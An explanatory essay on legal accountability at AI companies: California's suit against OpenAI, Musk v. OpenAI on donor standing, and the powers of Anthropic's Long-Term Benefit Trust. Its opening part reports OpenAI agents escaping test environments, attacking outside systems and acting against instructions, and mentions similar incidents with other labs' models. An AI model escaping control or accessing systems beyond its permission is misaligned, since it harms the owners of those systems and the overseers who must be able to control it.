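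State officials responded to the attack over the next four months. In August a coalition of attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, refers to possible breaches of consumer protection and data privacy law. Bonta opened an investigation at the start of September. Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that by November 2 Jennings's office had also served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence.

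On November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in the name of the People of the State of California. He filed the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in San Francisco Superior Court, the court that the memorandum reserves for disputes under it.

The complaint mainly alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed protections from its experimental models and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

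He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If this is true, the meetings and notices OpenAI agreed to in 2025 had not given the state the information it needed most.

The complaint's caption cites two laws, neither of which concerns charities. California's unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state act against something that endangers or interferes with the community at large. The opening paragraphs describe OpenAI as "a leading artificial intelligence business" and argue that it has the same responsibility as "any business" to operate safely. They do not mention the memorandum or the Foundation's charitable duties.

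OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem. OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions. Pusateri said the company would keep working with Bonta's office.

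Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. But those incidents began with misconfigured test environments, whereas OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws in its defences and attacked in large numbers. The charge that OpenAI misled the public about its own precautions also does not depend on whether other laboratories share the risk.

Bonta returned to the case in his November 22 newsletter, writing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

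### What each legal route can achieve

Bonta could have made much the same accusation against the Foundation as a charity, since its directors must put the mission first. In a 2025 letter, he and Jennings had told OpenAI that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely. Which law he relies on affects what he has to prove and what he can win.

| Legal route | What the state must show | What a court could order |
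|---|---|---|
| Unfair competition law, used in the suit | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice | Changed practices, civil penalties and giving up profits |
| Public nuisance, used in the suit | A serious and unreasonable danger to the public | Steps to end the danger, possibly at OpenAI's expense |
| The 2025 memorandum | That OpenAI broke one of its terms | Probably an order to comply, since no penalty is specified |
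| Charitable trust law | That the Foundation's directors betrayed the mission or were careless with it | Removing directors, repaying the charity, or using the Foundation's powers over the PBC |

If the present suit succeeds, a judge might require OpenAI to test its models in stronger isolation, monitor them constantly or report promptly to the state. This would protect people well outside California, because an escaped agent can attack a computer anywhere. OpenAI may argue that a software test is too different from a polluted river or a blocked road to count as a public nuisance.

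The suit is less useful for changing who runs OpenAI. Neither law is designed to test whether the Foundation's directors were loyal to humanity, or whether people who sit on both boards can supervise themselves. Evidence that OpenAI had broken the memorandum might help Bonta show that its public promises were misleading, but he would still have to prove that OpenAI engaged in a business practice the unfair competition law forbids.

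If the Foundation had to pay penalties, money meant for humanity would also go to the state. If OpenAI Group paid $1 billion, the Foundation would still lose about a quarter of that through the fall in value of its shares. Under charitable trust law, directors who had harmed the Foundation might instead have to repay it.

Bonta says he sued because OpenAI put growth ahead of safety. That would fit either kind of case, so his reason for choosing these laws can only be inferred. He probably chose them because a charity case would be harder to prove. He would have to show what the Foundation's directors knew and how they reacted, and he says that OpenAI has withheld much of what his office asked for. Without that evidence, he can still try to prove that the tests were dangerous and the public statements misleading. The unfair competition law also lets him directly pursue the company that ran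 the tests and ask for penalties that the memorandum does not provide.

A less flattering explanation, which nothing in his public statements supports, is that he avoided a charity case because it would have invited criticism of his own agreement. OpenAI's lawyers could have pointed out that he had accepted the overlapping boards and a safety committee of part-time directors. But he has already risked the same criticism by suing OpenAI only a year after letting the restructuring go ahead.

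California's attorney general can still bring a charity case, because he reserved that right in the memorandum. The records he obtains in the present suit might supply evidence for it. Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, can sue the Foundation's directors there and may do so first. If her subpoena produces the safety committee's minutes from May to July 2026, she can see whether anyone told the directors about the agents' message board and what the directors did about it.

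## Musk v. OpenAI: can a donor enforce a charity's purpose?

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and later sued it for abandoning its charitable purpose. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, so no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed that purpose. But before the trial, the judge ruled that a donor could bring such a case, which most American courts have traditionally not allowed.

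### Why donors usually cannot sue

In 1986 the Carl J. Herzog Foundation agreed to give the University of Bridgeport, in Connecticut, up to $250,000 for scholarships in medical subjects. The university used the money for nursing students, then closed its nursing school in 1991. The foundation alleged that the scholarship money had gone into the university's general funds, and asked a court to order the university to set it apart again.

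In *Carl J. Herzog Foundation v University of Bridgeport* (1997), the Supreme Court of Connecticut held that the foundation could not sue to enforce the terms of its gift. A donor can reserve the right to do so, but the foundation had not. It had given the money away, so only the attorney general could enforce the terms.

Section 405 of the Uniform Trust Code changes this rule for charitable trusts by letting the settlor sue. But many donors give to a charitable corporation, such as a university, and they can sue under section 405 only if the gift itself created a trust. California has not adopted the code, so Musk could not rely on it anyway.

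California has its own exceptions. In *Holt v College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), a minority of a college's trustees objected when the majority stopped teaching osteopathy and turned the college into an ordinary medical school. The Supreme Court of California let the minority sue because an attorney general may not know what is happening inside a charity, whereas its trustees do. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Musk's case, quotes the *Holt* court's view that there was "no rule or policy against supplementing the Attorney General's power". The *Holt* court worried that members of the public would harass charities with lawsuits, but trustees are few and already responsible for the charity. Anyone else needs a "sufficient special interest" in the trust.

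Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code now lists who can sue over a breach of charitable trust by a non-profit corporation:

- the corporation itself, or a member suing in its name
- a director or an officer
- a person with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the assets, such as someone who gets them back if the charity breaks the terms of the gift
- the attorney general, or a relator whom the attorney general has approved

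Private claimants must notify the attorney general, who can join the case. The list of people who can sue does not mention donors or the people a charity is meant to help. Musk could have sued as a director until he left OpenAI's board in February 2018. When he sued six years later, he had to show that his gifts gave him an interest of his own.

### What Musk gave and on what terms

Musk paid OpenAI $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million towards its rent between 2016 and 2020. Most of the money went through other charities. The first payments went to YC.org, which collected donations for OpenAI until it had its own tax exemption. Later ones came from donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A person who pays into such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and can later recommend which charities should receive the money. The fund owns the money and does not have to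 follow the recommendations.

Musk said the terms of his gifts required OpenAI to remain a non-profit and to be open source, sharing its technology freely. He had no signed gift agreement, so he relied on messages. When Sam Altman asked him for $30 million over five years in 2015, Musk replied that they should discuss governance because he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that Altman later promised a "pure play" non-profit.

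By 2017 the founders thought they would need far more money than donors could supply. In September Musk told the others to start their own company or continue as a non-profit, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed themselves. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. Greg Brockman, another founder, gave a similar assurance but was less certain in his private notes. In November he wrote that if they became a "b-corp", a kind of for-profit company, three months after promising to stay a non-profit, "then it was a lie".

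Those notes helped Musk show that the founders had misled him, but the evidence on the terms of his gifts was mixed. Musk himself had proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company. In its certificate of incorporation, OpenAI promised to seek to open source its technology only "when applicable", which allowed some secrecy. His claim that OpenAI had to remain a non-profit was stronger, though the parties disagreed about what that meant. The non-profit had never closed, but Musk complained that it had moved its staff and nearly all its intellectual property into a business that made other people rich.

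### The attorney general refuses to help

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024. He dropped the case that June, a day before a judge was due to consider OpenAI's request to dismiss it. He remained free to sue again, according to CryptoSlate's *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against OpenAI*. He did so in federal court on August 5. An amended complaint in November added Microsoft as a defendant. It also added two claimants, Musk's AI company xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who had worked for him.

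Musk's side asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to join the case as a claimant, and named him as a defendant because he had not answered (Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Bonta asked the court to dismiss him from the case. He relied on the Eleventh Amendment, which generally protects American states from lawsuits in federal court, and also argued that the complaint made no proper claim against him (MLex, *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit*, 2025).

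Musk and Zilis also asked Bonta to make them relators, which would have let them sue in his name. Bonta refused on April 14, 2025, and OpenAI told the judge the next day in a *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Reuters reports that Bonta's office said Musk had not shown how his suit would benefit the public and seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for himself. Two months earlier, Musk had led a group that offered about $97 billion for them. His lawyer replied that Musk would not want to buy OpenAI if it kept its non-profit structure.

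By then Musk had lost a separate claim over deals in which OpenAI's directors had a financial interest. Under section 5233 of the Corporations Code, only the attorney general, relators and people who currently hold certain positions in the charity can bring that claim. Musk and Zilis had both left, and Bonta had not yet answered their request to sue as relators, so the judge dismissed the claim in March 2025. Bonta refused the request in April, so they could not bring the claim again as relators.

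### Did the gifts create a trust?

Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring until the trial. To get one, he had to show, among other things, that he was likely to win. In March 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused, calling the question of whether his gifts had created a trust "a toss-up". But she agreed that using tax-subsidised donations to fund a charity's conversion into a business would cause irreparable harm, and she offered an early trial.

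Trust law was more useful to Musk than contract law. Later in 2025, the judge dismissed his claim that the emails formed an express contract, because no document set out its terms (Courthouse News' *Judge tosses most of Elon Musk's OpenAI suit, but fraud claims remain* (2025)). A giver can create a charitable trust without any exchange of promises, by showing an intention to create one, identifying the property and choosing a charitable purpose.

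That October OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to reject the trust claim without a trial. Its lawyers argued that Musk had no standing as a donor, and that he was not the donor anyway because the money had come from intermediaries. They also argued that he had only supported OpenAI's general work, which does not create a trust. If someone gives a hospital $1,000 for whatever it needs, the money is an outright gift, but if they give it "to support medical research", a court may find that the hospital holds it on trust for that purpose.

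Gonzalez Rogers let the claim go to trial in January 2026. She thought a jury should decide whether Musk had attached his two terms. A purpose could be specific enough even if it matched what the charity already did, as when a donor gives money to a hospital for medical research. The intermediaries made no difference, because they had passed on the money as Musk advised. If using intermediaries did matter, she said, a large share of charitable trusts would become harder to enforce.

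On standing, the judge relied mainly on the American Law Institute's summaries of trust law. The 1959 version said that a settlor could not sue to enforce a charitable trust. The 2012 version says that a settlor can, and explains that every settlor has a special interest in the trust's purpose. California's courts often follow the newer version, though the state's supreme court has not squarely adopted this part of it. She held that Musk could sue both as the settlor and because he had a special interest.

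She also cited *L.B. Research and Education Foundation v UCLA Foundation* (2005), in which a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles. The donor said that the university had failed to appoint anyone qualified, and a California appeal court let the donor sue. But unlike Musk, who had only emails and texts, that donor had a written agreement under which the money would go to another medical school if the university broke its terms.

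Her ruling is reasonable, but it makes the requirement of a special interest easy to meet. If every settlor has one, anybody who gives $100 for a stated purpose can sue the charity. Under *Herzog*, a donor who wants to sue should say so when making the gift. That rule is clearer and gives the charity fair warning, but it is hard on small donors, who rarely have a lawyer. The California courts do not have to follow a federal trial judge's reading of their law, and after the verdict there was no reason to test it. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* therefore describes the standing of donors to AI charities as unresolved.

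Bonta, the attorney general, would not have needed to prove any of this. Since a 1953 decision, *Pacific Home v Los Angeles County*, California law has treated everything a charitable corporation owns as committed to the purposes in its own articles, whatever its donors said. The attorney general can enforce OpenAI's purpose of benefiting the public, while Musk could enforce only the terms of his own gifts, which might sometimes conflict with that purpose. If OpenAI built a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, publishing it would satisfy Musk's demand for open source but would be unlikely to benefit humanity.

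### The trial

The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026, and lasted three weeks. The jury considered claims that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them breach the trust. Unjust enrichment means unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense. Brockman testified that his stake in the company was worth about $30 billion.

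The claim against Microsoft depended on what its executives knew, because accidental help does not create liability. In a 2018 email, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He could not imagine they had funded an open project so that others could build a "closed, for profit thing on its back". In its defense, Microsoft said that nobody had told it of any duty to Musk, and that OpenAI had confirmed in its contracts with Microsoft that it was free to make the deals.

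Musk wanted the judge to remove Altman and undo the restructuring of October 2025. He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $134 billion to OpenAI's charity, not to him. That figure was about 3,500 times what Musk had given, because his expert traced part of the company's value back to the donations. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, puts the claim at $150 billion.

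Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. OpenAI replied that the museum was now one of the richest in the world, because the Foundation's stake in the business was worth about $200 billion. This is a good answer to a complaint that the charity lost money, but not to the complaint that it lost control of its work.

The jurors heard very little about whether OpenAI was building AI safely. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from arguing about it and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions on the subject. She said a federal court might one day hold a trial over AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial".

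On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They did not go on to decide whether his gifts had created a trust or whether anyone had broken it. They also did not consider OpenAI's argument that Musk's own conduct, including his attempts to hire away its staff, should bar his claim. **The merits of the case remain undecided.**

The jury was advisory, so the judge made the final decision. She accepted the verdict immediately, dismissed the claims and said she would issue a short written ruling. Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states. Goldman notes that an appeal would be difficult because the date when Musk's time to sue ran out is a question of fact, and appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact.

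### Three years for Musk and ten for the attorney general

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, starting when he discovered the breach or should have discovered it. He sued on August 5, 2024, so his claim was too late if the three years began before August 5, 2021. He had two years to sue for unjust enrichment, so the cut-off for that claim was August 5, 2022. The cut-off for his claim against Microsoft was November 14, 2021, three years before he added the company to the case. devtake lists the same three dates.

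Musk said he understood what had happened only when Microsoft prepared to invest $10 billion, a deal announced in January 2023. He argued that until then OpenAI had changed gradually and told him little. When OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, Altman wrote to him that investors knew they "should never expect a profit". Altman does not seem to have told him that the cap on profits was above $250 billion, or that the non-profit was handing over most of what it owned.

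OpenAI replied that Musk had known enough years earlier. Altman had sent him draft terms for the subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk ignored both, but then asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit. The most damaging evidence was Musk's public comment in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". That belief gave him good reason to find out how it had happened, and he still had almost three years to sue.

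Section 12596 of California's Government Code gives the attorney general much longer, ten years from the time a claim arises, to sue a charitable corporation or its directors. The table compares the two periods for three events, assuming that each event was a breach and that the claimant knew of it at once.

| Possible breach | Last date for a donor such as Musk | Last date for the attorney general |
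|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces its for-profit subsidiary, March 2019 | March 2022 | March 2029 |
| Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion, January 2023 | January 2026 | January 2033 |
| OpenAI restructures, October 2025 | October 2028 | October 2035 |

Musk sued in August 2024, more than two years too late for the first event but in time for the second, so the two sides fought over when the breach happened. Bonta could still sue over either event, but he would find it harder to challenge the restructuring because he promised in 2025 not to object to it.

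Musk may also have lost the longer period when Bonta refused to make him a relator, because as a relator he could have argued that the ten years applied to a suit in the attorney general's name.

There are good reasons to give a donor less time to sue than the attorney general. Witnesses forget, and other people commit money assuming that nobody objects. Microsoft had invested $3 billion by the spring of 2021 and more than $13 billion by the end of 2024, which made the business much harder to unwind. But a time limit normally penalizes claimants for neglecting their own rights, whereas Musk was asking for money for a charity. If his claim was sound, the public lost $134 billion because he was slow. The attorney general has longer to sue, but that protects the public only if he is willing to do so.

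### When the enforcer is a rival

Musk founded xAI in 2023, the year before he first sued. OpenAI called the lawsuit part of a "pattern of harassment" (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). After the verdict, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said that Musk had held back his claims so he could use them against a competitor he could not beat in the market (Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026)). With the jury out of the room, the judge called the trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk was warning about a for-profit AI company while building one himself.

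A rival can profit from such a suit even if every dollar of damages goes to charity. Removing Altman and undoing the restructuring would have disrupted OpenAI just as it was raising money and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rival can also time its suit to do the most harm. Or it can drop a good case in return for a private favour, which would leave the charity with years of legal fees and no benefit.

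Nobody else had brought the claim to trial. The Californian petitioners had no standing, and the Hershey alumni had lost theirs in Pennsylvania's highest court. Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, negotiated with OpenAI instead of suing it. Musk could afford years of litigation and had a strong motive to look for evidence. His case made Brockman's notes public, and Zico Kolter and Bret Taylor testified under oath about how the Foundation supervises safety. Even Gonzalez Rogers, who had often questioned Musk's motives, said after the verdict that this was "an important issue to be tried" (askhoma's *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

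This reply is only partly convincing. Bonta and Jennings won the charity a larger stake and kept it in control of the business by threatening to use their powers, while Musk won nothing for it. But the attorneys general negotiated in private, and OpenAI never had to answer for what it had done before 2025. A trial could have ruled on that conduct, which is a reason to allow a rival's suit if the judge can keep the remedy from serving the rival.

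Gonzalez Rogers had divided the trial in two and kept the question of remedies for herself, so she could have accepted Musk's evidence that OpenAI broke a trust but refused to remove Altman if that would have helped xAI more than the charity. She could also have asked Bonta what the charity needed. A court could also require its approval for any settlement, to prevent a rival from selling the claim.

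The University of Western Australia's commentary, *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, concludes that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a non-profit's duties. That is fair, but Musk was unusually badly placed to enforce them because he had left the board, waited years to sue and become a competitor.

A serving director would be a much better claimant. Gonzalez Rogers held that section 5142 applies to OpenAI's non-profit although it is a Delaware corporation. If she is right, a Foundation director can sue without having donated and without Bonta's permission. Kolter and Paul Christiano, who have no seats on the board of OpenAI's for-profit company, would be the obvious claimants. Their nine colleagues could vote against a lawsuit but could not end it by removing the director who brought it, because the Supreme Court of California held in *Turner v Victoria*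 (2023) that directors who sue and then lose their seats can continue the case.

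## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: a purpose trust for humanity

Anthropic was never a charity, so it has no charitable purpose for an attorney general to protect and no donors who could sue as Musk did. It relies instead on a Delaware purpose trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees elect a majority of Anthropic's board. The lawyers who designed the trust wrote that the company and certain long-term stockholders can enforce it. Although the trust exists for the long-term benefit of humanity, members of the public cannot enforce it.

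Since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, anyone with about $2 million of its stock has been able to sue the directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. This is a second, cheaper way to get to court, but Delaware law makes such a case very hard to win.

### One share and four directors

The trust owns one Class T share in Anthropic. The share pays nothing, but its holder elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the American public, describes the trust as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees". The trustees should gain nothing from a higher share price.

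The trust has the same purpose as the company. The trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated public benefit. That benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity. The trust has no beneficiary who could claim the stock it holds.

Anthropic explained in 2023 why it had created the Trust. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company or refuse to deal with it, but the general public can't bargain over a risk that the company creates for everyone. Such risks are externalities, and Anthropic thought that AI might produce larger ones than any earlier technology. Because Anthropic was a PBC, its directors could consider the public's interests, but they didn't have to answer to the public. So Anthropic created the Trust as "a different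 kind of stockholder". It expected the trustees to stay out of everyday business and concentrate on extreme risks, for example by making sure that managers test future models for catastrophic dangers before trying to be first to market.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Only one of the original five remains, the chair Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity. Paul Christiano, another of the original five, is now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other current trustees as Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard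 physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty in late October.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the filing and thought the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). That seems fair, judging by the trustees' careers. The filing promises expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but the four current trustees cover AI safety much less well than the other three fields.

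The trustees do not run Anthropic, but the company must notify them before certain major steps, and they can ask it for information. It may refuse a request to protect customer confidentiality, or if the work involved would clearly outweigh the benefit. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, says that the trust can stop company decisions. It could most obviously do so through the directors it elects.

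According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), Anthropic's charter required the company to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model, for example by giving a copy to another company. If the trustees objected, they could replace any of their four directors who supported the transfer, and the board could then vote it down.

This works only if the trustees keep their board seats filled. Jay Kreps, one of the directors they had chosen, resigned in May 2026, and they had not replaced him by October 7. For more than four months, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other stockholders, so the trustees lacked the majority they had the right to elect. The charter at that time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie.

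### Who can sue the trustees?

Morley and colleagues write that Anthropic can enforce the trust, but stockholders can do so only in groups that have owned a large enough percentage of the company for long enough. They do not state the percentage or the period.

Anthropic kept the agreement private for three years. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company then filed its "trust and founder agreements" as the last two exhibits to the registration statement of October 26, 2026. Anyone who wanted to sue would have to start from the filed wording, because Anthropic rearranged its shares for the offering and may also have changed the right to enforce the trust.

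On the 2023 terms, Anthropic would be a weak enforcer and an unusual example of the friendly enforcer. Its board would normally decide whether the company sued the trustees, but the trustees elect most of the board and can remove the directors they elect. Any of those directors who proposed suing the trustees would risk removal.

Stockholders are more independent of the trustees, but they have a financial reason to sue only when the trustees' caution reduces their returns. Suppose the trustees' directors hold back a model that would earn $10 billion, because nobody understands how it behaves. Large investors might sue, arguing that the trustees had neglected the financial part of their purpose. If the trustees instead read the same warnings and let the company release the model, the investors make money, and the people at risk have no right to sue. The residuary legatee in the case of the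 black mare had the same conflict of interest.

Some stockholders do care about more than money. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, and together they own roughly 9% of the company. They might well qualify as a group that can enforce the trust. But the co-founders also run the company, so if they sued the trustees for being too passive, they would be complaining that the trustees had failed to restrain their own company.

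A claimant's chances would depend on how definite the complaint was. A judge could order the trustees to fill an empty board seat, just as one could order the trustee in Cheltenham to unlock the sports ground. A judge could also remove a trustee who took a bribe. Showing that the trustees had balanced profit and humanity badly would be much harder, because the trust agreement's purpose leaves that judgment to them. Compensation would mean very little, since the trust's only important property is a share that pays nothing.

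### What the public and the attorney general can do

The lawyers' 2023 account describes no role for an attorney general or a member of the public. The trust is very unlikely to count as a charity, because part of its purpose is to look after the stockholders' financial interests. Caleb Diplock's will only allowed spending that was not charitable, whereas the LTBT requires its trustees to consider private profit. The LTBT is still valid under Delaware's purpose trust statute, but the attorney general does not enforce it on the public's behalf.

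A teacher in Manila who worries about AI would probably also fail if she asked the Court of Chancery to appoint an enforcer, because her interest is the same as everybody else's.

Attorneys general do have powers over Anthropic itself. California could bring a consumer protection suit like the one against OpenAI, and Delaware could ask a court to revoke Anthropic's charter. Neither power would let a state make the trustees do their job, and a court is unlikely to shut down a $1.5 trillion company because its trustees were idle.

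The public gets some information from Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a promised annual series, which sets out five goals and ends with a commentary from the trust. In the foreword, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, says of the progress Anthropic claims that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Publishing the report goes beyond Delaware law, which requires a PBC to report on its public benefit only to stockholders, and only every two years. A reader who finds a false claim in the report can publicise it, but can't require the trustees to answer.

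### Removing the trust without suing anyone

Enforcing a trust means making its trustees follow its terms. Overriding it means changing those terms or abolishing the trust, even if the trustees have done nothing wrong. Zach Stein-Perlman worried about both in AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He was suspicious of the clause that lets stockholders enforce the trust, though he admitted he did not know what it meant. The power to enforce is less worrying than the power to override, because a stockholder enforcing the trust still has to show that the trustees broke its terms.

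His concern about overriding the trust was better founded. In 2023 Morley and colleagues described three ways to change it:

- the trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change
- the trustees and Anthropic's directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees had the power to elect most of the board
- a large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees

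The second way should no longer be available, because the trustees can now elect four of the seven directors. Anthropic called the third a "failsafe". It argued that people rarely get something so new right the first time, and that a design mistake should not be permanent. The required supermajority would grow as the trustees gained power, because people would have more experience with the trust by then and more would be at stake.

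This is a reasonable argument for some kind of override. The trustees choose their own successors, so without one, foolish or corrupt trustees could keep control of the board indefinitely. But AI Lab Watch pointed out that outsiders could not judge the failsafe without knowing the percentages. A few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to use it. Even if they never did, trustees who knew that the stockholders could abolish the trust might avoid annoying them. Stein-Perlman mainly demanded that Anthropic publish the agreement. He did not argue that the trustees should have as much power as possible.

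Press reports have put the threshold for removing the trust at 85%. That is high, but its significance depends on which shares count. When loops examined the version of the company's charter in force in early October 2026, it gave other stockholders no way to override the trust. Turning the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes. From this, loops concluded that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

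The Trust was never powerless. Organising an 85% vote to take away the trustees' power would take time, and in the meantime they could replace four directors, who could dismiss the chief executive. That may be enough to stop an imminent dangerous release.

### Who can override the trust now?

Anthropic's offering closed on November 20, 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion. That price valued the whole company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026). The shares sold make up about 6% of the company and give their buyers very little control over it.

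| Class of share | Who holds it | What it votes on | When it ends or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote in total | No end date |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | An employee who joins a rival loses it |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote, including the election of directors the trust does not choose | Ends once fewer than three co-founders have remained in that company for 90 days |
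| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Becomes Class A if sold to an unrelated buyer |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of the directors | No end date |

Class F lets the co-founders win any general vote on which most of them agree. If they can't agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The co-founders would keep this power even if they gave away nearly all their other stock. But Class F does not let them choose the trust's directors.

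The founders need the employees' support to overrule the trust, and Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the two groups together can do so. Changing the trust is presumably one of the "certain limited matters" on which Class E shares vote.

If an 85% threshold still applied, and Class F counted for its usual 50.1%, no group could reach it without the founders, because everyone else together has only 49.9%. The founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. The calculation would be different if the agreement counted shares by class or by value.

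On either basis, the danger has moved since Stein-Perlman wrote. Amazon and Google are less of a threat to the trust now that business partners mostly hold shares without votes. **The people best placed to remove the trust are now the people who run the company.**

The employees make it harder for the founders to abolish the trust in order to release something reckless, because the founders would have to persuade people who understood the risk. Employees often know more about a model's dangers than the trustees do, and some joined Anthropic because of its mission. But they also work for the founders, and many would lose money if the trustees blocked a profitable product. An employee who leaves for another AI company in protest loses the Class E vote.

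Employees may side with a popular chief executive against the board meant to supervise him, as they did at OpenAI. Stokel-Walker recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back, and most of the directors who had removed him left. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave, whereas Anthropic's staff could side with the founders in a similar crisis and vote to override the trust. One case doesn't show how Anthropic's employees would behave.

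Anthropic defends Class F by arguing that the company needs people who will put its mission first. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, quotes the filing's description of the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Impatient investors with ordinary votes could elect directors who wanted quicker profits, and this concern is realistic. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is expected to spend its first years on the stock market asking for patience while it burns through billions of dollars.

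But the trust already protected most of the board from investors. Class F mainly adds protection for the founders' own view of what the mission requires, and the founders have very large financial stakes in the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argued before the offering that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery" (Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*). The trust is part of that machinery because its members are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. If founders and employees can disable it together, it is a check only while at least one of those groups supports it.

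The filing also covers what happens after the founders leave. Once Class F ends, the board will divide into three groups that serve three-year terms, which makes it slower for an outsider to take over. The trust would then become the most powerful body in the company, if nobody had removed it by then. Anthropic has also provided for the trust's removal, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the public benefit if someone without the trust's commitment acquired the Class T share. However, they would no longer be chosen by anyone with a duty to consider humanity.

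### Suing the directors instead

A stockholder who thinks Anthropic is neglecting humanity can sue the directors without involving the trustees. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a duty under Delaware law to balance the same three interests named in the trust's purpose, whatever happens to the trust.

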